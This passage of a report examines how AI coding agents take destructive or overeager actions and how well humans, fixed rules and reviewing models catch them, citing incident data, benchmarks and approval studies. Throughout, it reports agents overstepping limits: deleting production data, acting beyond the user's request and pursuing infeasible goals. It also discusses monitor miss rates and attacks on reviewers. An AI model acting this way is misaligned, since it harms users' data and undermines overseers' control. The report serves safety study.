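These incident reports don't show how often agents do harm, because they don't include the number of actions that went well. Suppose that agents run a billion commands a day and ten serious deletions become public each month. The true rate would be one serious deletion per three billion commands if every victim published an account, but one per three million if only one victim in 1,000 did.

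The public cases are also unrepresentative. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than about a slightly wrong file, and someone who lost family photographs might tell nobody. Reporters prefer cases in which the agent apologized. Founders with large audiences, like Lemkin and Crane, get a quick response from the company involved, which may be why the best-documented cases ended in recovery.

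Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two new incidents as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. A month without reported incidents may therefore mean only that nobody has looked for them yet. Data leaks are especially hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Even Anthropic, which has full records of its own agents, collected only 52 real overeager actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. It probably omits any action that an employee approved without reading and that caused no visible trouble.

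Incident reports, including these three, also don't show whether agents delete production databases more often than the people they replace. Engineers did this long before they had agents, so a company deciding whether to use one needs that comparison. Still, one documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible and to identify what made it worse, such as a missing delay or a token with too many permissions.

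### Simulated tests

Researchers can use simulations to count safe actions as well as harmful ones, without damaging real systems. An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. Building a realistic bank or email server for every test takes a lot of work, so they used a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent under test called a tool, this second model generated a plausible result based on the tool's description. Another model then evaluated the full record to determine whether the agent had done something risky.

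Ruan and colleagues wrote 144 test cases using 36 sets of tools. Even the safest agent they tested failed in 23.9% of cases. People who reviewed the failures ToolEmu had found judged that 68.8% would be genuine failures in the real world. The researchers wrote the cases to expose risks, so the 23.9% didn't describe ordinary use even in 2023, and the models are now far out of date. The lasting contribution was the method, which lets researchers test agents with dangerous tools without connecting real ones.

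*Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a real desktop inside a virtual machine. Blind goal-directedness is their term for pursuing the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in the situation. The 90 tasks cover three forms: ignoring important context, guessing when the request is ambiguous, and pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal. The agent in Anthropic's log that guessed which job to cancel would fit the second form.

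Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed this behavior in 80.8% of cases on average. A language model graded the cases and agreed with human graders 93.75% of the time. Instructing the agents to be careful lowered the rate but left a substantial risk. Every task contained a reason not to just carry on, so the study measures how agents handle such situations, not how often users create them.

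Models from 2026 have done better, but even the strongest ones tested by Shang and colleagues often acted unsafely when they couldn't safely do what the user had asked. Their failure rate in those situations was over a thousand times the rate of destructive actions that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests count different kinds of harm, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of situations, since OpenAI's simulations weren't limited to situations like these.

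A company can combine the two kinds of figure if it knows how often its agents meet a situation where they should stop. If that happens once in 1,000 tasks and the agent goes ahead in 30% of those cases, about three tasks in 10,000 go wrong. An agent that completes 100 tasks a day would make such a mistake about once a month.

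## How well users, rules and second models check actions

By late 2026, many agents let users review each proposed action themselves, leave the review to fixed rules or a second model call, or skip it. The second model call allows or blocks an action before it runs. The choice matters because people miss most of the dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval all day.

### The choices that products offer

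In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network use. In Auto mode, now the default for new interactive sessions, a reviewing model makes these decisions. A third mode, bypass permissions, runs almost everything immediately, much like Auto-GPT's continuous mode.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and by default asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. The user can answer these requests or send them to a reviewing model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that using the reviewing model changes who answers the requests but not the sandbox's limits. A setting called full access removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

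Deep Agents Code, a coding agent from the software company LangChain, has three similar modes. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, has only two.

| Product | The user decides | A reviewing model decides | Nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Auto (default) | Bypass permissions |
| Codex | Requests to leave the sandbox (default) | The same requests, with Auto-review on | Full access |
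| Deep Agents Code | Manual (default) | Auto | YOLO |
| Azure SRE Agent | Review (default for incidents) | Not offered | Autonomous |

The products also differ in how they handle approval requests when no user is present. By default, Claude Code's scripted runs and the Agent SDK refuse any call that needs approval and doesn't get it. Microsoft's scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, but the agent's overall setting defaults to Review and must be changed before any task can act alone.

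For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They concluded that users often have to choose between frequent permission prompts and a reviewing model they can barely control. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, the agent still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

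### Rules written in advance

A fixed rule compares a proposed command with a pattern and gives the same answer every time. Claude Code has rules that allow a command, ask the user about it or deny it. In simplified notation, a company might write these for the disk-space agent:

```
allow   df *
allow   apt-get clean
ask     rm *
```

The agent could then measure the disk and clear the package cache without interrupting anyone, but it would have to ask before deleting anything with `rm`. The rules don't distinguish the last good backup from rubbish, so the person who answers the prompt has to check what is being deleted.

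People often write much broader rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Some allowed every shell command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same thing in practice. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also written rules this broad, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In auto mode, Claude Code ignores such broad rules, so the reviewing model still receives the commands.

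In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well rules protect people who don't work in software. 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and asked the user about the rest. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

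| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules did worst, mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions when prompted. In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. The participants had no real money or data at stake, and Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain.

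### Approval without evaluation

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that they review prompts carelessly, because most proposed actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. But they may reject a plan just to improve it, so some of this gap would remain even if they read every prompt carefully.

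In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weak user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups).

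A prompt for the disk-space agent would have the same defect if it showed only `rm -rf /srv/backups-old`. Microsoft's documentation has a better sample prompt, which shows the service the agent proposes to restart, the reason, and a warning that the restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without a close look. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to how closely someone checks approval prompts, and it can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

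Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were not more careful. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the gap doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, but warnings alone seem unlikely to fix the problem.

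Microsoft advises teams to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous wherever they consistently approve. Switching is reasonable only if somebody judged each proposal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Even careful approvals are limited evidence about rare harm, because ruling out a 1% risk takes hundreds of harmless actions.

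Scrutiny also seems to decline over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. Reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in early reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while they put less effort into comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Some of the extra trust in agents may have been justified, but Yu and colleagues consider habit under a growing workload the better explanation. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from answering prompts.

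### People and a reviewing model on the same commands

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

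People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the model for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

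The setting probably exaggerates these large differences. Anthropic sells the product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not protecting their own code, so a wrong click did them no harm. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to recognize for a reviewer that works from text. In the DataTalks.Club incident, by contrast, the danger depended on what a state file contained.

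People in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions when they decided on every action themselves, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and seven of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad shell command in a long series of ordinary ones. Their task was closer to how people use a coding agent, where nearly every prompt is harmless and users have learned to expect that.

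Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

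This comparison comes from real work rather than an experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so nobody can convert them into a rate of harm for ordinary use without knowing how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged.

### How much harm reviewing models miss

As Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, file reads and edits inside the project folder run without review, because version control makes such edits easy to inspect. A second model reviews shell commands and most other actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, the model goes over the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

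Anthropic's reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on the 52 real overeager actions it had collected.

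| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

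If each of an agent's actions has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, the agent has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 1,000 actions. A check that misses 17% of harmful actions reduces the risk per action to 0.017% and the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions to about 16%. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates.

| Check | Share of harmful actions stopped | Chance of any harm in 1,000 actions |
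|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| People after 50 prompts, August test | 5% | 61% |
| People overall, August test | 13.6% | 58% |
| Reviewing model, March test | 83% | 16% |
| Reviewing model, August test | 89% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. This is optimistic because a reviewer, like an agent, can repeat the same mistake on every server.

Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. A second model reviewed the other 720 actions, approving 713 and denying 7. In a separate test on artificial cases of overeager behavior, it denied 90.3%. Because the model doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, it can't stop a harmful deletion there, so preventing harm also depends on what the sandbox lets the agent reach.

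#### Tests by outsiders

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a smaller benefit. The researchers gave an agent 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could easily end in harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode, a reduction of only a quarter. Both the agent and the reviewer used models from other companies, and the run without approval used a different harness. The test is therefore weak evidence about auto mode with Anthropic's own models, but it does suggest that the design can't compensate for every shortcoming of the models used with it.

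Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute many of the misses to the fact that reviewing models evaluate the text of a command, while its effects depend on the files it acts on. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access, lists the changes for a reviewing model, and keeps or discards them based on the model's verdict. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

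Caper's researchers also built pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, where the command was harmful in one and harmless in the other. A reviewer that could only predict the effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands, while Caper's reviewer, which saw the observed effects, blocked 1.0%. The result is impressive, though the researchers designed both the system and the tasks. For the disk-space agent, a trial run would confirm that the folder disappears but wouldn't show whether anyone has another copy.

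More information also helped Anthropic's reviewer. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on artificial attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is less informative about the reviewer because there was almost nothing for it to catch. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without permission checks.

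In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) distrusts such protections against planted instructions because a model may not give the same answer every time. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox is more dependable for protecting anything the agent never needs to touch, but, like the container Zechner recommends, it can't judge actions within its limits. A sandbox and a reviewing model complement each other, and the vendors don't present a reviewing model as sufficient alone. Anthropic says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

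### What an allow-or-block decision leaves out

A reviewing model decides whether an action may run. It roughly judges the chance and size of a loss and considers what the user asked for, but it doesn't estimate the benefit B in the expected-value formula or compare the action with alternatives.

Auto mode would probably block the `rm` command in the disk-space example, since Anthropic's default rules cover the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It would probably also block the command if the folder held only duplicates, because the reviewing model doesn't receive the output that could show this. After a refusal, the agent has to propose something else. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of such refusals. The agent's model still determines the next proposal, which could be a search for another copy or a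 different deletion.

The check also does little to stop actions that are safe but not worth their cost. The accounting agent that made over 15,000 paid calls was trying to repair a record, as its users presumably wanted, and no single call was destructive. A reviewer that checks for destructive or unauthorized actions might well have approved each call.

Approving a plan comes closer to a comparison, because the user can reject a whole approach before the agent starts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems also let a user who refuses a command during a run rule out the approach behind it. But somebody still has to think of the better approach. In the earlier example, clearing the package cache was worth 5.97 points and looking for another copy of the backups first was worth 9.70. If the agent proposes clearing the cache, a reviewing model can correctly approve it, and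 nobody will look for the copy that would have let the agent free 38 GB.
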